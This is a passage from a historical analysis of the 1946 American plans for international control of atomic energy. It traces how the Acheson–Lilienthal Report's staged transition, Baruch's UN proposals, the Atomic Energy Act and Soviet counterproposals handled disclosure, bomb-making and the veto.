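Physical transfers could be more gradual. Some parts of the American programme would have to close, some would pass to the Authority, and others would stay where they were while the Authority built counterparts abroad.

### The American position after a collapse

The Board's assurance that a collapse would leave the United States in a favourable position is easy to accept for the first two stages. The country would have lost scientific secrets, but it would still have had its bombs, plants and experienced workers, and no rival would have had anything comparable without building it in secret.

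Once the Authority owned the production plants, the assurance depended on their location. Oak Ridge and Hanford would still be in Tennessee and Washington State, and the Board did not think the Authority could defend its plants against the country they were in. A United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". The American government could therefore take the plants back by force if the plan failed. In the chapter on organisation, the Board estimated that a country that seized such plants would need a year or more to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. Americans who had already built bombs would presumably have needed less time than anyone else.

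The advantage was meant to disappear eventually. The Board wanted the charter, the treaty that would create the Authority, to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those within its reach, the others would have similar facilities of their own. Once this was done, a collapse of the system would leave the major powers roughly equal in atomic materials. This does not answer Bush's objection about the Soviet armies, because if atomic facilities are equal, the side with the larger army still has the advantage. The stages postponed that problem until the Authority had operated for some years and, if all went well, governments had more reason to trust one another.

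The strength of the American position also depended on when the United States would stop making bombs, and no date had been set. According to Acheson's letter, the plan did not require the country to stop when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work, though it would have to stop at some stage. The letter left the decision to the American government, without recommending an early or a late date. Bush and Groves both signed the letter, but it did not mention their earlier suggestion of storing the material as bars. A historian quoted by Wu concluded that, by taking no position, the Report implied that the United States would go on building bombs. If it did, its stockpile could have been larger at the third stage than at the first, and its position in a breakdown would have improved for a time as the plan advanced.

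The Board recognised that other countries would see the same period differently. While Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all on American soil, it wrote, other nations had no security against atomic attack except the peaceful intentions of the United States or whatever their own secret programmes could provide. They would feel safer only as the Authority put similar plants within their borders. On the committee's schedule, that could hardly happen before the third stage, after every participating country had accepted international control of its uranium.

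### The order the plan required

The Board held that some steps of the transition had to come in a particular order for the plan to work. The other steps could have followed many different schedules equally well, and the choice among these mattered only to whether governments would accept the plan. The Board left that choice to negotiation.

The report fixed only a small part of the schedule. Delegates had to receive enough information to discuss the plan before they could agree to it. Once the Authority existed, its first major task had to be finding and controlling raw materials, which the Board called "an essential prerequisite for all further progress". Since every bomb begins with uranium, an Authority that took over the factories while unknown mines stayed in national hands would control very little. The Board expected this task to be hard because the Authority needed a geological survey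 that was reliable but not prohibitively difficult, as well as access to national territory, which the Board considered a political as well as a technical problem. The task only had to begin before the others, since the Board expected it to continue indefinitely.

The Board also suggested several early activities that it considered reasonable but not strictly necessary. The Authority would set up laboratories, establish links with national and private research institutions, and allow the use of radioactive tracers and small research reactors. It might also need planning boards and an interim system for recording activity in raw-material production and in the American production plants. The Board mentioned this recording system only in passing, but any useful records of the American plants would presumably have revealed some production figures well before the Authority took over the plants.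 Those figures were among the secrets that the Committee on Declassification wanted to keep longest.

Everything else was open to bargaining, including the dates for transferring Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos, the fissionable material and the bombs. The Board wrote that a charter could forbid a step until a given number of years had passed, or until the Authority's work on raw materials had become effective enough. The charter could also leave the judgement to the Authority, which might have to certify that it had raw materials under satisfactory control before it took on certain other functions. With a fixed number of years, every government would know when the United States had to act, but the date would arrive whether or not the controls worked. A test of effectiveness would avoid that problem, but somebody would have to decide when the Authority had passed, and a government that wanted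 delay could always argue that it had not.

The Board stopped there on the grounds that the order and timing of the negotiable steps might be "decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but would not affect whether the controls worked. The right choice depended on the motives and interests of the governments involved and on the political background of the talks, so five consultants in Washington could not settle it in advance. This was a reasonable division of labour for a technical body, but it meant that the most detailed American plan left open when the United States would give up its bombs, the question other governments were most likely to ask.

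The division was also less clear than the Board suggested. The Board wanted the Authority to study explosives so that it could guard against secret bombs, yet it treated the date of that research as negotiable, and the Acheson committee put it at the end of the transition. This delay, a concession to American security, would have left the Authority less able to recognise an unfamiliar kind of bomb programme during the early years of the transition, when governments would have had the least experience of trusting each other.

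### The danger of releasing too little

Most of the American debate concerned the harm of releasing too much information. In its section on the transition, which Atomic Archive reproduces, the Board also warned that a "too cautious" release might prevent the Authority "from ever coming to life".

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argues that the Authority needed technical mastery of atomic energy to protect the world against atomic warfare. It would have to plan and do research before it could build reactors or develop power, and it needed the information early enough for that work to be useful. If the United States withheld the knowledge for a field until the Authority had proved itself there, the Authority could never prove itself. There would then be no effective safeguards, and their absence would justify further secrecy.

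The Board treated the schedule as a promise by the United States as well as a protection for it. An agreement among governments on the sequence and timing of the stages would also set a minimum rate of disclosure. The Americans would have to hand over whatever the Authority needed for its operations, when it needed it. They could negotiate hard over the schedule beforehand, but they could not later slow the releases out of nervousness.

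On the third stage, the committee wrote in Acheson's letter that the Authority would need industrial know-how by the time it was ready to take up production. The Board's point about planning implies that the Authority would have needed much of this know-how well before any plant changed hands. For a while, the United States would have been sharing its engineering knowledge while it still owned all the plants. This would have been uncomfortable for anyone who, like Groves, thought know-how was the most durable part of the monopoly, although the United States would have kept a strong material position if the plan had broken down during that period.

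A promise of this kind is hard to enforce when only one party knows what it possesses. The Authority's engineers could ask for the operating records of a Hanford reactor, but not for the solution to a problem they had not yet met. For example, an outsider would not have known to ask about the wartime poisoning of the Hanford reactors, which Groves cut from the Smyth Report. The Board hoped that the quality of the staff and the good faith of governments would overcome this difficulty. Congress took the other course in the Atomic Energy Act, which, if applied strictly, would have produced the deadlock the Board had described.

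### Thorium and denaturing

Information was already limited before there was an Authority to receive it. In their introduction, Barnard and colleagues wrote that security had prevented them from including all the facts they had considered, though they thought the published facts were enough for a useful appraisal. Two technical points in the Report show how much readers had to take on trust.

One subject of disclosure was denaturing, which means mixing an atomic explosive with another isotope of the same element so that it is hard to use in bombs. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. Denaturing affected the whole design of the plan because, if the Atomic Development Authority could supply nations with denatured material, they could run some power plants themselves and fewer activities would be reserved to the Authority. Other countries would also have more warning if someone seized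 denatured stocks.

The Report stated this possibility without the technical facts behind it, and within days of its publication on 28 March people were asking how much safety denaturing gave. Groves called together Manhattan Project scientists, who wrote a statement that the State Department released on 9 April. Twelve men signed it, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the Board. In the statement, which Atomic Archive reproduces, they attributed the confusion to security restrictions that had kept the technical facts from the public.

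The scientists added that for some explosives, denaturing would not entirely prevent a weapon but would greatly reduce its effectiveness. Removing the added isotope would require plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building them and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, the delay might be only some months, so it would be unwise to count on even a year without reasonable assurance that none did. The scientists concluded that denaturing would probably help within the proposed system, but that no system could rely on it alone.

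This was a useful correction, and more careful than much of the public discussion. But the scientists did not name the added isotopes, say how much of each was needed, or give figures for the loss of explosive power. Readers could not check the scientists' judgement and had to rely on the reputations of the twelve, all of whom still worked for the Manhattan Project or advised it. Later experience has cast doubt on the idea. Zaidi and Dafoe remark that fissionable material cannot technically be made unusable for dangerous purposes in the way the plan assumed. This is too sweeping for uranium, since most power stations now run on fuel too dilute for a bomb, and a government would need a separation plant to enrich it further. The criticism is fairer for plutonium, which nobody has found an equally reliable way to spoil.

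The other point concerned thorium, which readers of the Report knew could yield an explosive with the help of uranium. Wu notes that the process, in which thorium absorbs slow neutrons and turns into fissionable uranium-233, was still secret in 1946. The Board therefore proposed prohibiting thorium in reactors but did not explain why. The rule was sound, but a government with thorium deposits could not work out from the published text how much thorium in a reactor would be dangerous, or whether a narrower rule would be enough.

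The confusion over denaturing arose among the American public before the UN Commission's delegates first met in June. But the delegates had to start from the same published Report, and the first scheduled release was supposed to give them what the Report left out. To judge the rules on denatured fuel and thorium for themselves, their scientists would have needed data on how particular isotopes behave under neutron bombardment. The Committee on Declassification had put some of that data in Class Two, for later release.

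## What the Baruch Plan changed in the schedule

Acheson and Bush had agreed that the American negotiator should work out the details of the stages, but Baruch, who took that role, worked out very few of them. He put fourteen numbered points to the UN Commission on 14 June 1946, and only the twelfth and thirteenth dealt with stages and disclosure. Before listing these points, he stated the conditions on which the United States would stop making bombs. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report had left that question open, so this short passage changed the schedule more than points 12 and 13 did.

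### Points 12 and 13

In point 12, Baruch said that governments should first adopt a charter defining the Authority's powers. The Authority would then need time to organise itself, so control would "have to come into effect in successive stages." The charter could either fix the stages or set out some means of moving from one to the next. The Board of Consultants had described much the same choice between a timetable and a test, and Baruch did not choose either.

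The Acheson committee had wanted stages to test other governments and to protect the United States if the plan collapsed. The only reason Baruch gave for them was that the Authority needed time. Wu observes that Baruch treated stages almost as a procedural matter, and that the Americans told the UN Commission very little about how stages related to American security. Delegates could find that argument only in the Report, which Baruch offered to distribute.

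Under Point 13, the United States promised to release during the talks the information "essential to a reasonable understanding of the proposals which it advocates". Anything more was "dependent, in the interests of all, upon the effective ratification of the treaty". Once the Authority existed, the United States would join other nations in giving it the further information it needed for its work. The United States would also yield control of its atomic activities to the Authority, to the extent each stage required.

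| Subject | The Report and Acheson's letter | Baruch's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Information during the talks | What delegates and legislatures need to judge the plan and weigh alternatives | What delegates need to understand the American proposals |
| Condition for the next release | Governments establish the Authority | Governments ratify the treaty and create the Authority |
| Later releases | Most of the remaining science, then know-how, then bomb design | Whatever the Authority needs, in no stated portions |
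| End of American bomb-making | At some stage, which the American government would choose | After control is working and punishments are in place |
| Punishment of violators | Not covered | Fixed in the treaty, with no veto |
| Judge of whether a stage is complete | Possibly the Authority, if the charter says so | Left to the charter |

The ratification condition was a smaller change than it looks, because governments could hardly have created the Authority without a treaty. But Baruch did not say how many countries had to ratify. In December 1946 the UN Commission's majority recommended that control take effect only after every country whose participation was necessary for success had signed and ratified. These countries must have included the Soviet Union. One government could therefore have stopped all the later American disclosures, even to countries that had ratified.

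Baruch also did not separate the last three releases in Acheson's letter. He did not distinguish the remaining science from industrial know-how, or mention the design of the bomb. The Authority would eventually have needed that design, since he wanted it to have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, but he gave no indication of when the United States would disclose it.

In point 2, Baruch asked other governments for a disclosure of their own by making complete information on the world's uranium and thorium one of the Authority's earliest aims. He said governments could plan production fairly only after everyone knew where the deposits were. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its ore early in the process, as would the United States, which was still secretly buying up foreign uranium.

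In practice, the first release contained no secrets. The scientists who advised the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported in September that all their information was non-secret and already published. They had worked from scientific journals, the Smyth Report, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the April statement on denaturing, and two volumes of summaries from the American delegation. They saw no reason to doubt the accuracy of this material, but the Americans had not given much of it in full or described the experiments behind it. This was less than the Board had thought delegates needed.

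### The end of bomb-making

Baruch described what would happen once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. They would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of existing ones as the treaty required, and the Authority would have "full information as to the know-how for the production of atomic energy."

Baruch put the end of bomb-making late in the schedule, a question on which the Acheson committee had taken no position. His conditions ruled out a halt during the talks and left little room for the gesture Bush and Groves had suggested in 1945, which was to store new explosive material as bars. Truman took the same position when he wrote to Baruch in July. According to Wu, he insisted that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm.

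Taken literally, the promise about know-how conflicts with point 13. Baruch wanted the Authority to manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, so withholding the know-how until control was in effective operation would have caused the deadlock the Board had warned against.

The conflict disappears if Baruch's statement that the Authority "shall be in possession" of full information describes the end result rather than when disclosure starts. Under point 13 the Authority would receive know-how in portions as it needed them, and would have all of it by the time control was working everywhere. Baruch probably meant this, since he had taken most of his plan from the Report. But he then repeated that the United States' "full contribution" depended on control "becoming fully effective", so a suspicious government could reasonably conclude that know-how would come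 last.

Baruch's promise to stop making bombs was also unclear, because he did not define "effective operation." If the term included the transfer of Oak Ridge and Hanford to the Authority, the promise added little. The Authority would own what the plants produced, leaving the United States with no new material for bombs, although it might still have old stocks. If the term did not include the transfer, the United States could have continued making bombs while the Authority controlled mines and plants in other countries.

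### Punishment and the veto

Baruch based his case for punishment on how much warning the world would have. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, he said. Once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might make a bomb in twelve months, or much less if it had prepared secretly. On this argument, each later stage would reduce the protection the United States got from its lead. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment to make up for the loss, and he said no veto should protect a violator.

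The Board had made a similar estimate of about a year but had not proposed any punishments. Its members expected a serious violation to lead to war, and thought arranging punishments was a political matter outside their competence. Conant had told them at the start that sanctions were for the Security Council to consider. The men who had produced the Report unanimously opposed Baruch's idea when they met his group, apparently because they thought it unworkable. Baruch's side replied that the Report offered only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable.

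Baruch later consulted the Joint Chiefs of Staff. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz doubted that penalties would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz supported them. Truman approved the idea, although the United States had itself insisted on the veto when governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945, so that the Security Council could not order American forces into action without American consent.

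The critics of the clause abolishing the veto had a good case. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would mean war, and the clause could not supply armies or make other governments willing to fight. The UN Commission's majority also recognised in December that a grave violation might give other countries the right to defend themselves under Article 51 of the Charter, which requires no prior vote. The clause would still have denied a violator a legal means of delay, which has some value if speed matters as much as Baruch claimed.

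Baruch's demand for punishments affected the schedule because he made them a condition for ending bomb-making. In the Report, the timing of American transfers depended on the Authority's readiness and the dates governments had negotiated. Under Baruch's plan, it also depended on agreement on the veto. The United States recognised in its memorandum of 2 July that the treaty might have to amend the Charter, and an amendment needed ratification by all five permanent members. As long as any of them refused, the United States could keep making bombs without departing from its own proposal.

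The punishments would also have fallen unevenly during the transition. Baruch listed five kinds of offence:

- illegal possession or use of an atomic bomb
- illegal possession or separation of material suitable for a bomb
- seizure of a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilful interference with the Authority's work
- running dangerous projects without a licence or in breach of one

Baruch's penalties would have done little to enforce the American side of the schedule. His list of punishable violations did not include late disclosure or refusal to hand over a plant on the agreed date, though lawyers might have stretched "interference" to cover them. American bombs would presumably have remained legal until the treaty required their disposal, while a secret Soviet plant could have been a crime as soon as the treaty took effect.

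### Who would declare a stage complete

Baruch did not say in June who would judge when each stage was over, and the delegates considered several answers over the next six months. In early July H. V. Evatt, the Australian who chaired the UN Commission's first meetings, suggested that the Authority should decide when bomb-making ended and when governments dismantled the existing bombs. The American delegation welcomed his general approach, but its memorandum of 2 July proposed that the treaty should specify when and on what conditions national atomic weapons became illegal. The memorandum also listed the sequence and timing of the transition as a subject for the treaty, without giving dates for the ban or the transition.

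On 5 December, Baruch proposed for the Americans a change in who would decide when one stage was complete and the next should begin. His text, which Gromyko (1946) sent to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, put a step-by-step schedule in the treaty and had the UN Commission supervise the transition and make that decision. The majority adopted this clause almost unchanged on 30 December.

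Under the UN Commission's majority rule, seven votes could have certified a stage, and the United States could usually count on more than seven. A treaty might have set a different voting rule, but the Commission's majority did not recommend one. In principle, seven members could have declared a stage complete over American objections, obliging the United States to hand over its next plant. This was unlikely with the membership of 1946, but six seats belonged to elected members of the Security Council, who changed from year to year, so no government could know who would vote on the difficult stages.

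Giving the decision to the UN Commission was also hard to reconcile with the American position in July. The Americans had argued then that other bodies should accept the Authority's findings unless these were clearly wrong or outside its powers, because its staff would be expert and its work essentially non-political. Whether the uranium mines were under control was a question for such a staff, but in December the Americans gave it to national delegates, who would probably consider political disputes over places such as Berlin or Greece as well as uranium.

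The majority extended the ban on the veto at the same time. In June Baruch had said he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem", meaning punishment. The December recommendations also denied every government a veto over inspection and the Authority's ordinary work. Baruch's draft of 5 December, at least in the Russian version that Gromyko sent, had asked the permanent members to agree not to use their veto to shield a violator. In the final text the majority recommended that no violator have any legal right to such protection, "by 'veto' or otherwise". Under these clauses and the majority rule for certifying stages, a permanent member that had ratified the treaty would have had no formal way to block the schedule at any point.

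### The Atomic Energy Act

Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, Congress limited what any American negotiator could promise through the Atomic Energy Act, approved on 1 August 1946 (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, 1947). Section 10 banned the sharing of industrial information, and Congress would lift the ban only when "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against destructive use were in place.

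Congress's phrase resembles one in the declaration of November 1945, in which Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King offered to share information on practical applications of atomic energy as soon as "effective enforceable safeguards" could be devised. Congress, however, required the safeguards to exist already and reserved for itself the judgement of whether they did.

On its own, this ban would have caused the same deadlock, but section 8 of the Act allowed later international commitments to override it. Any part of the Act that conflicted with a later treaty approved by the Senate, or a later international agreement approved by Congress, would lose its force. A ratified treaty containing a disclosure schedule would therefore have overridden the ban without a separate joint resolution. Since Baruch had already made the later disclosures depend on ratification, the Act did not contradict point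 13.

It did make Baruch's promise harder to improve, because the President could no longer offer industrial know-how before a treaty as a sign of good faith, even if he had wanted to. The schedule would also have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, where Vandenberg and others had been watching for premature disclosure since 1945. Baruch was describing a real obstacle when he said that American commitments were subject to "our constitutional processes".

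The Act also left the United States without a settled body to handle atomic information during the main technical talks. Truman did not name the members of the new agency until 28 October, a month after the UN Commission's scientists finished their report, and the members first met on 13 November.

### Stages in the UN Commission's reports

The delegates never negotiated the stages in detail. A note in the American memorandum of 2 July had encouraged them to leave the subject until later by suggesting that they discuss the Authority's charter first. The Americans thought that once the delegates understood the Authority's functions, they would find it easier to agree on the rest of the treaty, including the sequence of the transition and the date for outlawing weapons. In their first report, the delegates listed the transition among the important questions that they had considered "only in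 broad outline" and still had to study. Their one recommendation on it was the paragraph about a treaty schedule and certification by the UN Commission.

In 1947 the delegates wrote specific proposals on research, mines, refining, reactors and inspection. Little of this work concerned stages. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) lists only scattered references to stages among the specific proposals. The longest run of entries, on pages 203 to 211 of the second report, falls within the debate about destroying existing bombs.

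According to Wu, the Soviet Union proposed amending the first report to call for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The majority had written "disposal", meaning dismantling the bombs and using the nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. The American delegate argued that the real question was who controlled the fuel. The Soviet delegate answered that nobody could discuss control apart from destruction. The two sides could not agree on what "destruction" meant, and each definition implied a different order of steps.

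The majority's own position set no date for disarmament. Its members held that countries should give up their atomic weapons at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone. This was a test of effectiveness, like one of the options in the Report, but it included no measure of success. The Board had suggested that control of raw materials might serve as one.

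By mid-1947 American officials doubted that they could reach any agreement. Osborn (1947), the deputy American representative on the UN Commission, telegraphed Washington on 13 June that the delegates might fail to reconcile the two positions within three months. He suggested sending both plans to the Security Council, hoping that an open comparison would eventually move the Soviet government.

On 2 December, Osborn (1947) wrote to Dean Rusk at the State Department and gave a reason for avoiding the remaining subjects. The major delegations had agreed to go no further than the Authority's organisational structure, and to work on that only if it caused no serious disagreement. Anything later on the list would raise "controversial political questions not yet ready for solution". Osborn did not name stages, but the index of the second report places them on the page after organisational structure,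 together with prohibitions and punishments, so they were very probably among the subjects the delegations put off.

They had access to expert advice. Osborn was arranging a meeting with consultants for 12 December to discuss the third report, and his list included Conant, Groves, Oppenheimer and Barnard, who had all taken part in the arguments over stages in March 1946.

In the third report, of May 1948, the majority repeated the first report's paragraph on stages word for word. It acknowledged that more detail would be desirable, but thought it pointless to elaborate "until agreement on the basic principles of control has been reached." This was sensible if the order of the steps was a detail, since a timetable would be useless if the Authority was never created. But the Soviet delegation considered the order one of the basic principles, so the majority had stopped discussing one of the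 questions on which it was waiting for agreement.

American officials were by then preparing for a vote in the General Assembly. In the State Department's *United States Views on the United Kingdom Aide-Mémoire of August 2, 1948* (1948), they agreed with London that the impasse was "much broader than the atomic energy issue itself" and reflected the Soviet Union's whole attitude to the world. They wanted to hold the Soviet delegates to a debate on the specific proposals that the UN Commission had produced over two years. The Commission had produced only the December 1946 paragraph on stages.

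## Why the Soviet Union objected to the order of the steps

Soviet diplomats believed that the American schedule required their country to make concessions first. Their argument, pieced together from three years of speeches, was that the United States would keep its atomic bombs, and go on making them, until a late stage. Well before then, the Soviet Union would have to show foreigners its uranium and let them work on its territory, and it could not take back what they learned. A body whose members mostly voted with Washington would decide when to move from one stage to the next. The American government could therefore stop after it had received what it wanted but before it had given up its bombs.

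It is hard to judge how much weight Stalin gave to each of these points. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, and Gromyko wrote his speeches for an audience. Some cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, are now public and show some of what they told each other in private.

### The Gromyko plan of 19 June 1946

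Gromyko reversed the American order. Governments would first sign a convention outlawing atomic weapons, then set up what Wu quotes him as calling "a system of supervision and control" to make sure everyone kept it. Under the text he gave the UN Commission, *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (United Nations, 1946), governments would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing stocks within three months. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of his speech, they would also pass laws within six months to punish violators severely.

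In a companion paper, the United Nations' *Proposal concerning the organization of the work of the Commission* (1946), Gromyko proposed that the UN Commission set up two committees. One would recommend ways of exchanging scientific information, and the other would look for ways of making governments comply, including sanctions. He argued that the secret of producing atomic energy would inevitably spread to many countries, so governments should organise the exchange properly. The Americans agreed that their monopoly would end, but they wanted controls in place before they released most of what they knew, whereas Gromyko wanted the Commission to start organising the exchange at once.

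The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, denied that Gromyko's proposal was a plan at all. He saw a few principles and some suggestions about committees, with the form of control left deliberately vague. The criticism is fair, but Gromyko was vague mainly about what the Soviet Union would have to accept. He was exact about what the United States had to do, down to the number of months. Baruch had been fairly exact about the duties of other countries but had given no date for American disarmament.

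Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to destroy fewer than ten bombs, if Zaidi and Dafoe's figure for the end of 1946 is right. The Americans would still have had Oak Ridge, Hanford and the people who ran them, so they could have built more bombs sooner than anyone else. The Soviet Union would have given up very little, because it had no bombs to destroy and, since control would come later, nobody would have checked whether Kurchatov's project continued.

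Gromyko's proposal to ban the bomb also served a public purpose. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported on 22 June in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that Soviet newspapers had printed most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet described Baruch's proposal.

### American bombs during the transition

In July 1946, while delegates were discussing the two plans, American forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. That month Gromyko asked why nations should build up stockpiles if everyone agreed that atomic energy should serve only the benefit of mankind. The press report *Soviet's Proposal* also reports his prediction that a convention would make "a most favourable impression" on peace-loving states. According to another press report, *Russian Plan for Control*, he called his own proposal practical and thought other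 countries' plans looked radical on the surface but could not reach the goal.

Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands replied with a list of earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and on certain explosive projectiles. In an October speech to the organisation Freedom House, which Wu quotes, Baruch asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament in the cause of good will". In the resolution he introduced on 5 December, which Gromyko cabled to Moscow (English translation in Wilson Center 1946), Baruch argued that a ban on its own could neither ensure peaceful use nor protect the states that kept it from those that broke it. It therefore had to be part of a treaty that also created the control system.

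These are good reasons for not beginning with a ban. Bush had given another in March, when he pointed to the large Soviet armies. But Soviet delegates also objected to the end of the schedule, asking what assurance they had that the Americans would destroy their bombs once the controls were working. According to Wu, the American delegation never offered more than a pledge to do so when there were effective safeguards. Acheson had described the bargain to his colleagues in much the same way, saying that the United States would not give everything away on the day it agreed to the plan but "would promise to do so."

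Wu's study also quotes Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on these negotiations in the State Department and later wrote their history. He called the question of when the bombs would be eliminated "perhaps the most fundamental divergence" between the Soviet Union and the West. He suggested that the Americans stayed vague about the stages because, by January 1947, they had sent so many soldiers home that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked." He did not accuse the Americans of bad faith, but if his explanation is right, the Soviet delegates had identified a real weakness in the American position, since the Americans could not easily name a date for giving up a weapon that their defence had come to depend on.

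### Uranium and foreign staff

Barnard and colleagues had already put raw materials first in the March Report, though Zaidi and Dafoe ascribe the early survey of them to Baruch, who also made it one of the Authority's first aims. A Soviet objection to opening its uranium early was therefore an objection to the whole American approach, and Baruch's changes to the Report cannot explain it.

Baruch's team demanded less of mine owners than the Board had. Representatives of mining companies told Baruch that international ownership would upset wages and be very hard to manage. He asked only for "dominion" over uranium and thorium in the ground, with methods of control that could vary with local conditions. Wu notes that the UN Commission's first report did not require the Authority to own mines or unmined ore. But the American delegation's second memorandum proposed that the Authority own all mined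 uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union could have kept its mines but would not have owned the uranium and thorium they produced.

The Soviet Union would also have had to admit foreigners. In December 1946, the majority recommended that the Authority's representatives have "unimpeded rights of ingress, egress, and access" throughout the territory of every participating country. The delegates added limits in 1947, when they wrote 21 proposals on inspections and on ground and aerial surveys. Some of the proposals required inspectors to obtain a warrant. Even so, the delegates called the powers very extensive and said the Authority would be able to visit any accessible place.

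Soviet leaders had unusual reasons to dislike this. The historian Adam Ulam, whom Wu quotes, thought they regarded Western ignorance of conditions in their country as one of their greatest assets. Between 1946 and 1954, he wrote, foreigners who were neither diplomats nor communists could hardly enter the country, and the restrictions were tighter than during the purges of the 1930s. He thought the government was mainly hiding its weakness, above all how much industry it had to rebuild, rather than the police state, which few people in the West still denied. A more accurate picture might have encouraged Washington to press harder.

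If the plan had collapsed after the geological survey began, each side would have kept what it had learned from the other. The Soviet Union could have expelled the foreign geologists but could not have taken back their maps. The United States could not have taken back its scientific information either, and most of that was due for release by the time the survey began.

American science might have shortened a Soviet bomb programme, while the survey would have shown American planners where the Soviet Union's uranium was and how much it had, a question on which Groves and Bush disagreed. Geologists and inspectors would also have learned about Soviet railways and factories as they travelled. All this information would have gone to the only government with atomic bombs, whose officers had already drawn up a list of Soviet cities to attack.

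Control of the ore mattered more than knowledge of it. When raw materials passed to the Authority, the Soviet Union would have lost its legal supply of uranium for a bomb, years before the Americans had to hand over their plants. The United States would have put its own ore under the same control, so it could not have kept making bombs indefinitely without the Authority's consent. But it would have kept the bombs and fissionable material it had already made, and any refined uranium in stock. If the plan collapsed, the Soviet Union could have taken back its mines, but it would have had to restart its interrupted programme, while the Americans would have had working plants.

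The Board had a sound reason for starting with ore, since every bomb begins with uranium, but that reason does not explain why the plants had to wait as long as the United States wished.

### Votes in the UN Commission

From the beginning, Gromyko had reason to worry about being outvoted. In the telegram of 22 June, Smith relayed a Soviet press report that on 19 June, the day Gromyko spoke, the delegates of Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico had announced their governments' approval of Baruch's proposals. With the United States, that made seven of the twelve members. The Americans did not propose until December that the Commission certify each stage, but Soviet officials could already see in June that a majority supported Baruch's proposals.

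Molotov had already made a concession about who could take part in negotiations, and he soon came to regret it bitterly, according to *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will* (Pechatnov, 1999), a study of the correspondence between Stalin and Molotov. In September 1945, the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London to prepare peace treaties with Germany's European allies. Byrnes and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, proposed that France and China take part in discussing all the treaties. This went beyond what the allies had agreed that summer at Potsdam, but Molotov accepted it because the two countries would have no vote.

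American delegates answered the complaint about majorities by arguing that a country would give up its veto only by consent, when it signed the treaty, and only in matters of atomic energy. The rule that the great powers must agree would still apply everywhere else, they said. At Freedom House, Baruch added that every treaty reduces a nation's sovereignty to some extent, and that the freedom to make such treaties is itself part of sovereignty. The delegates were discussing the veto, but their argument about consent applies equally to the stages.

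This is a good answer to a charge of coercion, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to sign, which will still want to know how the votes are likely to go. The Americans had themselves refused to risk being outvoted when they insisted on a veto in the Security Council.

### Whether Washington could stop halfway

The claim that the Americans could receive everything and give nothing was too strong. By then the Soviet Union would have received science it could use in a later weapons programme. The Americans would also have lost by stopping partway, because they wanted the scheme to prevent other countries from building bombs, which they expected to happen without it. A Soviet government that felt cheated would have taken back its mines with more knowledge than before.

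But if Soviet delegates meant the things that would decide a war, their claim was largely correct. The American schedule put raw materials before the bombs, the design of the bomb, the production plants and industrial know-how. The United States could have paused after the raw materials stage by disputing whether the controls worked, and Baruch's list of punishable offences did not include late disclosure.

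Gromyko's proposed order had the same fault, but it put the United States at risk. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, and negotiations over control could then have dragged on or failed. Wu reports that the Soviet Union recognised that nobody could guarantee a second agreement after the first. If the Soviet Union had stopped there, it would have eliminated the American stockpile without admitting any inspectors. The United States would still have had its plants, so it could have recovered more easily than the Soviet Union could have under Baruch's plan, but without inspections it would not have known whether it needed to.

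Each government had thus proposed an order of steps that let it stop at a point that suited it. An order without such a point was hard to find because the United States had bombs and plants to hand over, while the Soviet Union had mainly territory to open to inspection.

### Ownership, inspection and the veto

Some Soviet objections were not about timing. In July 1946, Gromyko told a committee of the UN Commission that his government could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts", partly because of features that would have remained after the last stage.

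He objected most harshly to ownership. Commenting on the UN Commission's first report, he called the idea of an international body owning and managing atomic plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable." He said it would lead to interference in states' internal affairs and eventually to arbitrary decisions on matters that belonged to a state alone. Even if the United States had promised to destroy its bombs on the first day, this objection would have remained, because the Authority would still have owned plants on Soviet soil. In the second report, the majority tried to reassure governments by describing the Authority as a trustee for all the signatories and saying the treaty would limit what it could do with its property, but the Soviet Union remained opposed.

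Gromyko's early statements on inspection were almost as hostile. He told the committee in July that the proposed inspection was incompatible with the sovereignty of states. In the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, a report dated 31 July, he says that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only co-operation among nations could guarantee control. The sovereignty objection did not depend on the order of the steps, but part of the objection to inspection did, because foreign inspectors were more dangerous to the Soviet Union while the Americans still had bombs and could use what the inspectors found.

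He also refused to let a majority punish a great power. Delegates had thought he wanted each country to deal with violators inside its own borders, but on 31 July he said that the Security Council should also act, with sanctions if necessary. He would accept nothing that weakened "in any degree" the rule that its permanent members had to agree, so the Council could have punished a small state but not the Soviet Union or the United States.

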